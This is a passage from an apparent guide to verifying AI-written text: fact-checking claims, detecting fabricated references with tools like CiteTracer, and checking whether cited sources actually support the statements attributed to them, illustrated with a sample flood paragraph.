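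The 2026 models do much better on some kinds of claim. In a competition on checking scientific claims, *SciTrue* (2026) combined several models and came first in three of four categories and joint first in the other. GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 were the strongest single verifiers, and adding them raised accuracy on pairs of claims in the development set from 93.5% to 96.2%. Most of the remaining errors came from the benchmark, not the models. *GauntletScore* splits each claim into parts and has more than one model check each part independently. Its program was frozen before the test began, and it matched the best published checkers on LLM-AggreFact.

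### Strict verdicts, missed passages and answers from memory

Daghighfarsoodeh, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2026), in *Peerify*, looked at what verifiers' mistakes consist of. Their program checks statements in peer reviews against the manuscript under review, with "partially supported" as a fourth verdict. For the error analysis they used 500 claims taken from the manuscripts themselves, so "supported" was always correct. They read 150 errors, 30 from each of five models:

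| Cause of the error | Errors | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Too strict: right passage found, but a fine detail was not repeated word for word | 83 | 55.3% |
| Search missed the supporting passage | 54 | 36.0% |
| Output that the program could not read as a verdict | 13 | 8.7% |

All 150 were false alarms, because every claim was true. The analysis therefore doesn't measure how often the same models accept a false claim, and it would be a mistake to tell a verifier to be less strict about details. The most common complaint was about details such as exact counts, and sentence 1 fails on an exact count. It seems safer to keep the strict verdict and show the reviewer the passage, since a person can dismiss a minor objection in a few seconds.

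A more direct remedy for missed passages is to give the model the correct paragraph. When Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues did this with o4-mini, another OpenAI reasoning model, its accuracy rose from 90.4% to 98.8%. With the entire manuscript, its accuracy was 86.6%. More text does help some models. In *Beyond Verdicts* (2026), GPT-5 was best at recognizing false scientific claims when it had the full study, while Qwen3-32B did best with selected passages.

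Real reviewers' statements were much harder to check than sentences from the papers. Scored against labels based on the manuscript, the best combination of model and search judged 51% of them correctly. Reviewers mix fact with opinion, and the paper often doesn't clearly support or contradict what they say.

Bad evidence can make a model's verdicts less accurate than no evidence. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 on 63 real-world claims. The model judged 51 correctly with no evidence, 24 with passages from a simple keyword search, and 55 with the correct evidence. Some of the drop with keyword search may have come from the model reasonably refusing to rule on useless passages. The 51 correct verdicts without evidence also mean that a high score on public claims partly measures what the model already remembers.

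A model may check a claim from memory even when the prompt forbids it, and memory is a poor basis for checking recent events, such as a flood last week. Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, tested for this by deleting the sentences a verifier had cited and asking again, up to four times. A verifier that relies on evidence should switch to "not enough information". On claims about Wikipedia articles, GPT-4o mini kept 45% of its original accuracy after the first deletion and 22% after the fourth, though other sentences in the article may have justified some of the early verdicts. On scientific and Covid-19 claims, almost none of the original accuracy remained after four deletions, so reliance on memory seems strongest for well-known facts.

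Ordinary training made models more likely to keep a verdict after its evidence was deleted. A Llama model trained on claims with their evidence reached 96% accuracy and kept 89% of that accuracy after the first deletion. When Deng and colleagues added training examples with the evidence removed and "not enough information" as the answer, the model still reached 96% accuracy but kept less than 1% of it after the deletion. These were small or older models, and newer ones may behave differently. Anyone can run the same test by deleting the passage that a verifier cites. If the verdict stays the same with nothing else to support it, that is a reason to distrust it.

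### When the evidence itself is at fault

A verifier can interpret a passage correctly and still give a misleading verdict if the passage is wrong, outdated or not an independent source, and the wording of the verdict won't show these problems.

Some true claims have no source that a search can find. Wan and colleagues say their method is limited when evidence is scarce, behind a paywall or on obscure sites. A search could easily miss the evidence for Sentence 4, on the position of the district capital, if the only good map is on paper. The checker can try local spellings and languages, a library subscription, or a call to the office that holds the record. If none of these works, the checker should label the claim "unverified". An editor can then decide whether to keep the sentence, but shouldn't treat it as false. The choice of source alone can change a score substantially, as it did when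 Amatya and colleagues replaced web results with Wikipedia.

Pages also stay online after they go out of date. Theologitis and colleagues note that their verdicts hold only for the stored copy of each database, and that a list of the five lowest enrolments may since have changed. In the flood example, a bulletin of 10 May might raise the number displaced to 48,000. Sentence 1 would still misreport the bulletin of 3 May, but its claim about the flood might have become true. A checker should put the date in both the claim and the query, and look for later editions. The checker should also compare the date in the claim with the date of the count, which can be weeks older than the page.

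Agreement between pages is much weaker evidence when they copy one another. If each of three pages has a one in ten chance of being wrong, all three will be wrong about one time in a thousand when their errors are independent, but one time in ten when two of them copied the third. An automatic checker that accepts support from any single document, as MiniCheck does, can pass a false claim because of one bad copy.

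Pages that repeat the same source count as one piece of evidence. For example, three news sites might all report 48,000 displaced people and credit "the government". Identical phrasing or a shared mistake suggests copying, and following the credits back might lead to a single bulletin that describes the 48,000 people as "affected" rather than displaced. A count from the camps' registers would be separate evidence. A primary source can still be mistaken or, in a conflict, propaganda, but finding it tells the checker whose statement they are trusting.

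Generated pages make both problems cheaper to create. *VEX-Bench* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that language models could produce convincing false articles, some citing real institutions. Producing them cost from a third to less than a hundredth of what it cost an automated agent to check them. A page may also have been generated from the text being checked, in which case its agreement with that text isn't evidence. Working out whether a machine wrote the page is difficult and mostly unnecessary. If the page links to the bulletin, the checker can judge from the bulletin itself. A page that leads to no source anyone can open shouldn't count as evidence, whoever wrote it.

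## Checking that a cited work exists

A citation gives the checker a place to look for evidence, provided that the cited work exists. The checker can confirm that a well-known paper exists in a few seconds. It is harder to identify real works that no database lists, and fabricated works that combine real names, real journals and plausible titles.

### Four searches and three verdicts

A reference checker splits each reference into fields, such as title, authors, journal and year. It follows any identifier or link, searches bibliographic databases and then the web, and compares the results with the reference field by field. It then labels the reference real, uncertain or fabricated. *Source or It Didn't Happen* (Li, Lin and Ma, 2026) describes a program of this kind called CiteTracer.

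CiteTracer can start from a PDF, where a reference may run across two columns or pages. One model transcribes the reference list, and a second compares each transcription with an image of the page and sorts the text into fields. A mistake at this stage, such as a dropped name, can make a genuine reference fail the check and look like the author's error. A parser that used only fixed rules got 85.6% of author fields right, and adding a language model raised this to 98.2%.

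The search has four stages, from the cheapest to the broadest:

1. A store of references that earlier checks confirmed, which starts out with a copy of DBLP, a computer-science bibliography.
2. Any link in the reference, such as a DOI, the permanent identifier that publishers assign to a paper.
3. Eight scholarly databases at once, including Crossref, OpenAlex and PubMed.
4. A general web search.

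CiteTracer stops as soon as one stage confirms the reference. A fabricated reference goes through all four stages, because one failed search is weak evidence that a work doesn't exist.

A working DOI doesn't confirm a reference by itself, since it may lead to a different paper. Nature (2026) describes a citation with a title much like that of a real preprint from 2021. The citation gave *Nature* as the journal, and its DOI did not lead to the preprint.

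A search engine hit can mislead too. Google Scholar creates entries for works it has found only in other papers' reference lists, so an invented work can have an entry. In *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, Tay traced one such work to papers dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT. The checker should look for a page from the publisher or a copy of the text.

When CiteTracer compares fields, simple rules first remove differences in capitals, punctuation and common abbreviations. In Li and colleagues' main test this settled 62% of references without a language model. For the rest, a model judges whether the remaining differences matter, and the program assigns one of 12 codes:

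| Verdict | Codes |
|---|---|
| Real | R1: exact match. R2: different format, such as initials for first names. R3: author list shortened with "et al." |
| Potential | P1: variant of a name, such as "Kate" for "Katherine". P2: non-academic source, such as a blog post. P3: minor details, such as page numbers, that no database records |
| Hallucinated | H1: wrong title. H2: wrong authors. H3: wrong journal or conference. H4: wrong year. H5: wrong identifier. H6: minor details that a database contradicts |

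The last label, "hallucinated", covers more than invented references. A real paper cited with the wrong year gets H4, though an editor only needs to correct a digit. Wholly invented references tend to fail on several fields, and the real fabrications that CiteTracer caught had an average of 2.24 codes each. The middle category also matters outside universities. The government bulletin in sentence 1 of the sample paragraph would probably get P2, and a person would have to find it.

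Reducing the comparison to a single score hides some of this. Neralla, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Detector*, tested a free checker on the AtomGPT website that rates the match of title (*t*), authors (*a*) and journal (*j*) from 0 to 100 and combines them:

score = 0.60*t* + 0.25*a* + 0.15*j*.

The tool labels a reference "likely hallucinated" if it scores below 60, "partial" from 60 to 79, and "verified" above that. A real title with entirely invented authors scores at least 60, so the tool never labels it likely hallucinated. On 100 known fabrications, the tool rated 66 likely hallucinated, 28 partial and 6 verified. The 28 partial references averaged 94 for title and 8 for authors. Someone checking by hand should therefore compare the authors even when the title matches perfectly.

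### What a set of fakes cannot measure

Li and colleagues ran CiteTracer on 957 fabricated references that conference organizers had found in submissions and rejected. It labeled 929 (97.1%) "hallucinated" and the other 28 "potential", so none passed as real. This is good recall, but the test does not measure false alarms. It contained only fabricated references, so a program that called every reference fabricated would have scored 100%. The set also leaves out any fabrications the organizers missed, which may be harder to detect.

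False alarms accumulate quickly over a reference list. If a checker wrongly flags a share *f* of genuine references, and its errors are independent, then for *n* genuine references

chance of at least one false alarm = 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

If a checker wrongly flags 1% of real references, an honest paper with 50 references has a 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or 39%, chance of getting at least one false flag. At a conference with 10,000 such papers, about 3,900 would be wrongly flagged.

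Measured false-positive rates are higher than 1%. Li and colleagues also built a test set that included genuine references. CiteTracer called 34 of 1,023 genuine references hallucinated when given a structured file, and wrongly flagged 69 of 1,015 when given PDFs. Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CiteAudit*, collected 2,889 genuine and 467 faulty references from real manuscripts and records. Their own system caught 444 of the faulty references and wrongly flagged 149 of the genuine ones. GPTZero, a commercial detector, caught 338 and wrongly flagged 1,358.

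| Checker | False-alarm rate | Expected false alarms in 50 genuine references | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical | 1% | 0.5 | 39% |
| CiteTracer, structured file | 3.3% | 1.7 | 82% |
| Shi and colleagues' system | 5.2% | 2.6 | 93% |
| CiteTracer, PDF | 6.8% | 3.4 | 97% |
| GPTZero | 47% | 23.5 | almost 100% |

The rows come from different test sets, so readers can't use them to rank the systems. CiteTracer's genuine references came from databases much like the ones it searches, which probably made them easier to confirm than the references in a typical list with old books and agency reports.

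In *CiteAudit*, GPT-5.2 raised no false alarms on 3,586 genuine references in a set built for the test, but it wrongly flagged 1,379 of the 2,889 genuine references from real sources. Shi and colleagues argue that their constructed set resembles real life because GPTZero caught 72% of the fakes in both sets. However, GPTZero's false-alarm rate rose from 17% on the constructed set to 47% on the real one. The constructed set may represent fake references well, but it understates how often checkers flag genuine ones.

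Precision also suffers because fabrications are rare. *GhostCite* describes a checker that flagged 2,530 of 2.2 million citations in papers from eight computer-science conferences. Sixteen research assistants spent about a month reviewing the flagged citations and found that 1,301 were to genuine works, 490 were to websites and other non-academic sources, and 739 were invalid. This means 71% of the flags were false alarms, even though the checker flagged only about 0.08% of the valid citations.

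The team also checked 400 citations that had passed and found none invalid. Any single citation that passes is therefore probably valid, but the result is compatible with an error rate of up to about 0.75%, which in a collection of this size would mean some 16,000 missed invalid citations.

An ordinary chatbot with web search can do some of this work. *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations* reports a pilot in which Claude Sonnet 5 flagged all 10 invented references in a list of 100, and Gemini Flash 3.5 flagged 9. The paper doesn't report how many genuine references they wrongly flagged. Thirteen older models did much worse in *GhostCite*, averaging 38% correct on a set where guessing would give 50%, though the search setting may not have worked properly for all of them. Shi and colleagues found that chatbots don't reliably search even when told to, so it is worth asking for a link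 to each work the chatbot says exists, and opening it.

### How often models invent references

Topaz, Zhang and colleagues removed one reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked models to supply it without web search (*Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, 2026). They searched for each title in four indexes and reviewed possible matches by hand. Of 24,518 responses, 55.4% were fabricated, with a title that matched no indexed paper. Another 30.9% were verifiable, with a real title and an identifier that led to the same paper. Most of the rest had a real title but no working identifier.

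The average covers models that fabricated at very different rates, from 10.2% of responses for Claude Opus 4.8 to 98.4% for the small Ministral 3B. For the five models released in 2026, the rate was 35.3%. The passages may also have been unusually difficult, because 50 of the 69 contained a fabricated reference when published, and some of those may have no suitable paper to cite.

Many of the references to real papers still contained errors. The journal was right in 97.1% of the verifiable references and the year in 95.8%, but the author list was right in only 51.7%. Typically the model gave the correct first author and invented the others. A checker that looks only at the first author and the year would miss these errors. Every field was correct in 14.9% of all responses and in 31.8% of responses from the 2026 models.

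Abstention, or declining to answer, changes how to read these rates. Claude Opus 4.8 declined 52.1% of the time, saying it couldn't supply reliable details. Out of 100 requests, it would decline about 52 and invent a reference in about 10 of the other 48, so 21.3% of the references it gave were fabricated. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fabricated in 13.0% of all responses and hardly ever declined, so its rate per reference was also about 13%. Opus 4.8 gave users fewer fake references, but a larger share of the references it gave were fake. An editor with a finished text sees only the references the model gave, so the rate per reference is the relevant one.

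The wording of the request also affects how often models fabricate references. All ten models in Naser's audit did so more often, by 12 to 24 percentage points, when the prompt asked for "recent and influential" work than when it asked for "seminal and foundational" work. Asking for more careful citation may not help. In *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, Davis and Mahmoud (2026) compared 36 documents from four systems and found more invalid references where the prompt set stricter citation requirements.

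The newest models do far better on at least one task. In *NitiBench+* (November 2026), a test on Thai law, only 0.2% of the statute sections that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Terra cited from memory did not exist. Statutes are probably easier than papers, since there are fewer of them and a guessed section number is often real. Some small models invented around a fifth of their citations even with a search tool available, because they rarely or never used it.

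Giving the model a list of real works prevents most invented citations. *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026) reports that when models chose from papers supplied in the prompt, at most 1.2% of their citations matched none of those papers. Text from a system that looks up its sources first should therefore need fewer corrections at this stage, though a cited work may still not support the claim.

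### How many reach print

Fabricated references in published papers are still rare but increasing fast. Topaz, Roguin and Gupta audited about 2.5 million biomedical papers for *Fabricated citations* (2026), a letter to *The Lancet*. One paper in 2,828 contained a fabricated reference in 2023, one in 458 in 2025, and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026).

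The news site The Decoder reports that the audit found 4,046 fabricated references among 97.1 million. That is about one in 24,000. A checker with a false-alarm rate of 0.01% would have produced about 9,700 wrong flags, more than twice the number of fabrications. Topaz told the reporter 林 that false alarms were the hardest technical problem (*AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, 2026). The team used a language model to screen the results and had people check them, reaching 91% accuracy.

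The true number is probably higher. The audit skipped references without a PubMed identifier, and its validation measured precision but not recall, as Practical Neurology notes. Zhao and colleagues, whose work Tay summarizes, give a much larger estimate. They audited 111 million references in four collections of papers and preprints and estimated that there were about 147,000 hallucinated citations in 2025 alone.

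*GhostCite* found at least one invalid citation in 1.61% of the 2025 conference papers it covers, up from an average of 0.89% over the previous five years. Its count also includes citations of real papers with badly wrong details, so it is not comparable with the *Lancet* figures. The earlier years show that invalid citations existed before chatbots. One wrong title for AugMix, a real paper, appeared in 16 papers and probably came from the "cite" button on OpenReview, a website that many conferences use. The increase in 2025 coincides with wider use of AI for writing, but neither audit could establish the cause.

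Peer review catches few of these errors because reviewers seldom look for them. *GhostCite* surveyed 94 researchers. Of the 30 who answered as reviewers, 77% said they did not check references thoroughly and 80% had never suspected a fake one. Among all respondents, 41.5% admitted copying reference entries into their own papers without checking them. The sample is small, and the real figures may be worse because people tend to overstate their diligence in surveys.

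At the time of the *Lancet* audit, publishers had neither corrected nor retracted 98.4% of the papers with fabricated references, Topaz told 林. Review articles had 16.7 fabricated references per 10,000 papers, compared with 10.6 for other papers. This is a particular concern in medicine, where clinical guidelines draw on reviews.

### Penalties in 2026

Conferences and publishers began to punish fabricated references in 2026. ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, rejected 647 submissions without review because they contained such references. Two other large computer-science conferences, ICML and ACM CCS, announced similar policies, according to Li and colleagues.

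In May, arXiv, the main preprint site for physics, mathematics and computer science, announced a one-year ban for authors who submit unchecked AI output. Its scientific director told CERN Courier (2026) that a ban requires "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation", such as citations to nonexistent papers. Research-integrity experts welcomed the rule but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale (Times Higher Education, *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’*, 2026).

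*The Lancet* automatically screens submissions for references that it can't find in databases. Deputy editor Sabine Kleinert said in *追问“幽灵文献” 对话《柳叶刀》副主编* (林, 2026) that the journal rejects papers with inappropriate hallucinated citations, even those it initially accepted. She also said that current tools can't always recognize convincing fake references.

One Chinese engineering journal, 《科学技术与工程》, goes further. Its October statement, which 岳 (2026) describes in *人工智能虚构史料、伪造文献频现，多家期刊声明抵制*, provides for rejection before publication, retraction afterwards, and a ban on all the authors from the publishing society's journals for three to five years, or permanently. The rule counts a real reference as forged if the author deliberately misrepresents what the work says.

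With penalties this severe, a false alarm can do serious harm. Li and colleagues say that a person should verify every flag before an editor acts on it, and that an error in a reference is not evidence of intent. Topaz's experience supports the point about intent. He used a chatbot to polish a commentary and checked the references, but a journal editor still found a fabricated one that the chatbot had inserted.

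Human verification is a lot of work for a large conference. GPTZero flagged 9,000 of the 700,000 citations in ICLR 2026 submissions as needing a manual check, according to *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations*. The organizers' rejections involved 807 citations, though the organizers may not have worked from GPTZero's list. It would be less work to start by sending each flagged citation to the submitting author and asking for a copy of the cited work. An honest author can usually clear up a false alarm in minutes.

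### Looking for Marten and Osei

Sentence 3 of the sample paragraph cites "a 2024 study by Marten and Osei" on floods and cholera. The first step finds two surnames, a year and a subject, but no title, journal, identifier or link. Checkers that search by title therefore have almost nothing to search for.

A person can search PubMed, Crossref and OpenAlex for the two names with "flood" and "cholera". The search should allow for other spellings, such as "Martens", and include 2023 and 2025, because a preprint and its published version often have different dates. A web search should cover aid agencies and health ministries, whose reports are often missing from scholarly databases. If none of these searches finds the study, the verdict is still only "uncertain", because the study could be an internal report.

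The next step is to ask whoever drafted the paragraph for the full reference. If they go back to the chatbot, it may supply a title, a journal, page numbers and a DOI. These details make the reference look more convincing, but they also make it much easier to test. The DOI might lead to a paper on dental implants, and the journal's table of contents might show a different article on those pages. Unlike a database search, a complete table of contents can settle whether the journal published the paper. *GhostCite* used the same method on a supposed 2021 conference paper, checking the full proceedings to confirm that it wasn't there.

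At that point the editor can mark the citation as fabricated and delete it. The claim that such floods double cholera risk still needs evidence, so the editor has to search for it again. Inserting the first real paper on floods and cholera that turns up would be a mistake, because it would pass every test in this section even if it never mentions a doubling.

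## Checking that a cited source says what the text attributes to it

A citation can have a working link and the correct title and authors but still misrepresent what the source says. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, distinguishes between whether a source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is good enough for the reader's purpose. A reference list often shows only that the sources exist.

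Some unsupported citations are easier to notice than others. *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine* (2025) includes instructions for an automatic checker with separate codes for irrelevant and misrepresented sources. Anyone who opens a vitamin C paper cited for a claim about bipolar disorder will see that it is irrelevant. A trial that found no benefit but is cited as showing a large one is misrepresented, which is harder to notice because everything except the result matches the claim.

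### Finding the passage and testing the whole sentence

The checker first has to work out which sentences a citation covers. A reference at the end of a paragraph might apply to only the last sentence or to all of them. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) audits research reports with a program that applies each citation to every preceding sentence in the passage that has no citation of its own. This is a reasonable guess about how models cite, but a citation can then fail the check because of a sentence it was never meant to cover.

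The next step is to find the passage. Searching for a number or an unusual name is the quickest way, but the checker should also read the text around it, since a table heading or a footnote can change what a number means. If the search finds nothing, the source may use other words or units.

The checker then compares every part of the sentence with the cited source. Suppose a text says that a camp opened in March and houses 6,000 people, but the cited page gives only the opening date. An editor can move the citation to follow "March" and look for another source for the number.

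*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) calls a statement "attributable to identified sources" if an ordinary reader would still accept it with "According to" and the name of the source in front. In the paper's example, a paragraph says that George Harrison was born on 25 February 1943 and that his first solo album came out in November 1968. The statement that he was 25 when the album came out is attributable to that paragraph, even though the paragraph doesn't give his age. The test deliberately leaves out whether the source is right or trustworthy.

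Finally, the checker finds out whether the cited work is the original source. A review article may say that a trial halved the death rate. Citing the review for this passes the "according to" test, but the review's summary of the trial could be wrong. The checker should follow the reference back to the trial's own paper, read it, and cite it directly if it supports the claim.

### Quotations and paraphrases

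A program can check a quotation exactly. It first removes differences that don't affect meaning, such as curly versus straight apostrophes or words hyphenated at the end of a line. Then it searches the source for the same string of characters. If the quotation contains an ellipsis, each piece has to appear in the source in the same order, and a person should read the omitted text to check that leaving it out doesn't change the meaning, as dropping a "not" would.

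The same comparison can check the quotations an automatic judge relies on. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) had a language model copy out the passages that support a sentence. Their program rejects any passage that does not appear word for word in the source material and prompts the model to try again.

A quotation that doesn't match the source's text may still be genuine, so the page itself needs checking. Scanning software may have misread a letter, and a translated quotation won't match the original. A match shows only that the words appear in the source, which may be quoting them in order to disagree or may qualify them in the next sentence. Hirsch and colleagues examined extracts that two research systems had copied verbatim from web pages, and judged that 3.8% of one system's extracts and 6.4% of the other's had lost context they needed.

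A paraphrase can't be checked by comparing its words with the source's, because a wrong paraphrase can share more words with the source than a correct one. If the source reads "Floods affected 48,000 people in the northern district", changing "affected" to "displaced" keeps seven of the eight words but changes the claim. "In the north, 48,000 residents felt the effects of the flooding" shares fewer words with the source but is closer in meaning. Checking a paraphrase therefore takes a person or a verifier, and verifiers are sometimes wrong.

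Asking the writer or the model for the exact words behind each cited claim makes the claim easier to check. A program can confirm that those words are in the source, so a person only has to judge whether they support the claim.

### Citation recall and citation precision

Two scores measure how well a text's citations support it. Citation recall is the share of statements that their citations fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that help support the statements they are attached to.

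Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, gave exact definitions of citation recall and precision for ALCE, an early benchmark that scored cited answers automatically. A statement gets 1 for recall if it has at least one citation and the cited passages together fully support it, and 0 otherwise. A citation gets 1 for precision if its statement is fully supported and the citation either supports the statement on its own or is needed for the cited passages to fully support it.

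Consider an answer with five statements and six citations, A to F:

| Statement | Citations | Fully supported | Useful citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | Yes | 1 |
| 2 | B | Yes | 1 |
| 3 | C | Yes | 1 |
| 4 | D, E | Yes, by D alone; E is about something else | 1 |
| 5 | F | No; F supports only half of it | 0 |

citation recall = 4/5 = 0.80

citation precision = 4/6 = 0.67.

The precision prompt in *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a method for training research agents, is looser and accepts a citation if it supports some key points of the statement. Source F would then count, and precision would rise to 5/6, or 0.83. With a lenient judge, precision can therefore be high even when many sentences go beyond their sources.

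Copying also raises both scores. Gao and colleagues found that a system could get almost perfect citation scores by returning the first passage it retrieved and citing it. They caught this by also scoring fluency and correctness. Even the best models of 2023 had much lower citation scores on "why" and "how" questions from Reddit, where their answers lacked complete citation support about half of the time.

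### Medical answers

*How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes SourceCheckup, a program that applied this kind of check to medicine. GPT-4 wrote one question from each of 1,200 web pages, drawn equally from the Mayo Clinic's pages for patients, UpToDate's articles for doctors, and a Reddit forum where people ask doctors for advice. Five models answered the questions and listed their sources. GPT-4 then split the answers into statements and compared each statement with every source in the same answer. The test was generous, because a statement passed if any of those sources supported it, even one listed for a different purpose.

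GPT-4 was also the judge. Three doctors rated 284 pairs of statements and sources, and GPT-4's verdicts matched the doctors' majority verdict on 88.0% of them. On average, the doctors agreed with one another on 85.2%.

| Model (January 2024) | Working links | Supported statements | Answers with every statement supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with web search | 99.2% | 69.4% | 54.3% |
| GPT-4 | 69.2% | 42.2% | 22.7% |
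| Claude 2.1 | 62.1% | 25.2% | 13.7% |
| Mistral Medium | 53.6% | 21.9% | 12.4% |
| Gemini Pro | 41.3% | 14.3% | 7.6% |

Web search nearly eliminated dead links, but almost a third of the statements still lacked support, and these were concentrated in certain answers. GPT-4 with search made about six statements per answer, so if the unsupported ones had been spread at random, only about one answer in ten would have been fully supported. They were concentrated partly because more than a fifth of its answers gave no source. The kind of question also mattered. Close to 80% of its answers to the Mayo Clinic questions were fully supported, compared with around 30% for the Reddit questions, which seldom have an answer on a single page.

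These models are long out of date, but newer ones can still give bad references with correct answers. According to *Accuracy Is Not Enough*, GPT-5 matched or beat senior trainees on a 2024 exam for orthopaedic surgeons, yet a third of its references were fabricated or misrepresented, including some that accompanied correct answers with sound reasoning.

### Search assistants and research agents

A research agent runs many searches and writes a long report with citations. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested nine public search assistants and research agents on 303 questions in August 2025. For each answer, a program builds two grids with a row for each statement and a column for each source. One grid marks the sources each statement cites, and the other marks the sources that support it. Citation accuracy is the share of marks in the first grid that also appear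 in the second.

GPT-5 scored 79.1% in its deep research mode but 31.4% in ordinary web search. In web search, about 41% of its relevant statements had support somewhere among the listed sources, so some of the bad citations were probably attached to the wrong sentence. An editor who finds an unsupported citation should check the answer's other sources before deleting the claim.

Some of the other results are hard to reconcile. Perplexity's research mode had a citation accuracy of 58.0%, but 97.5% of its relevant statements supposedly had no support from any listed source. The automatic judge's verdicts correlated only moderately with human ones (0.62, where 1 is perfect), so small differences between systems mean little.

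Onweller and colleagues audited 14 models in 2026, using 130 research questions. They checked whether each link worked, whether the page was on the right topic, and whether it supported the facts in the sentence. Six of the models show the pattern:

| Model | Link works | Right topic | Facts supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
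| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| OSS-120B | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

A reader who clicks a few links and sees pages on the right subject will trust the citations too much. The last column may be somewhat too strict. The program compared each sentence with one source at a time, so a sentence that correctly combined two sources could fail against both. It also counted uncertain cases as failures.

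Citations became less accurate when Onweller and colleagues let models search more. Raising the limit on searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150 cut the share of citations that supported the facts attributed to them from 78.6% to 16.7% for GPT-5.4 and from 80.0% to 57.9% for Claude Opus 4.6. The links still generally worked, and the cited pages were generally on topic. The researchers attribute the fall to information overload, which is plausible, but longer research may also lead a model to make more detailed claims, which are harder to support.

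Other audits give quite different numbers. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* cites a benchmark on which citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's research agent to 94% for Claude with search. The audits used different models, judges and rules for matching sentences to citations, so only results from the same audit can be safely compared.

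### Where a research agent goes wrong

A research agent often consists of several models in a chain. One summarizes search results, another writes notes from the summaries, and an "orchestrator" assembles the report. Hirsch and colleagues checked each model's output against its input, which let them trace an error in the final report to the step that introduced it. They tested three leading open-source systems on 20 questions.

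| System | Citation recall | Main fault in the final report |
|---|---|---|
| AI-Q | 58.7% | Missing or incomplete citations; about 31% of errors were hallucinations |
| MS-Agent | 28.5% | Missing or incomplete citations; about 11% were hallucinations |
| TrajectoryKit | 7.1% | Hallucinations, about 95% of errors |

Low recall can have very different causes. MS-Agent sometimes cited its own internal notes, which readers cannot open, for statements that might be accurate. TrajectoryKit often invented a precise statistic and cited a real source that did not contain it. An editor can fix the first problem by finding the page the note was based on, but has to remove the invented statistic.

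In AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors began with the orchestrator. The notes it worked from also had mistakes in 70.8% of the sampled sentences. On a larger set of 50 questions, replacing these notes with verbatim extracts from the cited pages raised citation recall from 64.5% to 69.7% and precision from 87.6% to 94.1%. A one-sentence instruction telling the orchestrator not to use uncited information raised recall almost as much, to 69.6%. The recall figures have standard errors of three to four points, so chance could account for some of these gains, but neither change made the reports noticeably worse.

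### Citations added after the text

Some systems write an answer first and look for sources afterwards. Gao and colleagues tested this by having ChatGPT answer factual questions without sources, then attaching the best-matching Wikipedia passage to each statement. The answers were nearly as correct as those written from retrieved passages (38.3% against 40.4% on their measure), but citation recall was 26.7%, compared with 73.6%.

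Even when a citation added this way supports its sentence, the sentence was not based on the source. This hardly matters for a simple fact, such as the date of a treaty, but it matters a lot on a disputed question, because a search for passages that agree with the sentence will tend to miss those that disagree. Readers may then mistake five supporting citations for a survey of the evidence.

A citation looks the same whether the agent read the source before or after writing the sentence it supports. A log of the agent's searches may show that it opened the page only after drafting the sentence. Without a log, the checker can search for contrary evidence. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) argues that research agents should link every key claim to specific evidence and keep contradictions visible, which would save the checker much of this work.

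### Tools that show the passage

A citation is much faster to check when a tool shows the supporting words beside the claim. Onweller and colleagues note that Anthropic's Citations API, a service for software developers, returns the exact position of the cited text in the source document. Gao and colleagues had their systems cite 100-word passages instead of whole web pages, partly because people can verify a short passage more easily.

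A program that highlights supporting passages can choose the wrong one. Hirsch and colleagues compared their program's choices with human choices, and the two agreed on 75% of the relevant sentences. If the highlighted words do not support the claim, the reader should check the rest of the source before rejecting the claim.

Such tools are useful for human writing too. *Agent Skill* (Turner, 2026) describes a set of instructions that lets an AI agent check a document's citations and produce a ranked list of problems with suggested fixes. Turner adds every reference by hand, which rules out invented ones, but had still cited a 2009 paper by Vicens and Bourne instead of their 2007 paper. Both papers exist, so checking only that the cited paper exists would not have caught the error.

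### Sentence 1 and the bulletin

Sentence 1 of the sample paragraph says that floods displaced 48,000 people in the northern district, according to the government bulletin of 3 May. The bulletin exists and is the original source for the government's count. A search for "48,000" finds the passage, which gives 48,000 as the number of people affected and 18,000 as the number displaced.

A judge that checks only whether the source supports some key points would accept the citation. The citation fails the "according to" test, because nobody who read the passage would agree that, according to the bulletin, floods displaced 48,000 people. Asking the writer for the bulletin's exact words would also have exposed the error, because the quotation would have contained "affected" rather than "displaced".

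The editor can change the number to 18,000 or the verb to "affected", since the bulletin supports either version. An agency ordering tents needs the number of people displaced, while one planning food aid may need the larger number affected. If the paragraph's purpose is unclear, the safest correction is to give both figures.

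## Checks that need no outside source

Finding evidence takes time, and a long report may contain hundreds of claims. Some checks use only language models to look for signs that a claim was a guess. These checks can't establish that a claim is true, but they can help an editor decide which claims to look up first. An editor can ask the model that wrote the text the same question several times, examine the numbers it computes as it writes, or have a model review the finished text.

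### Asking the same question several times

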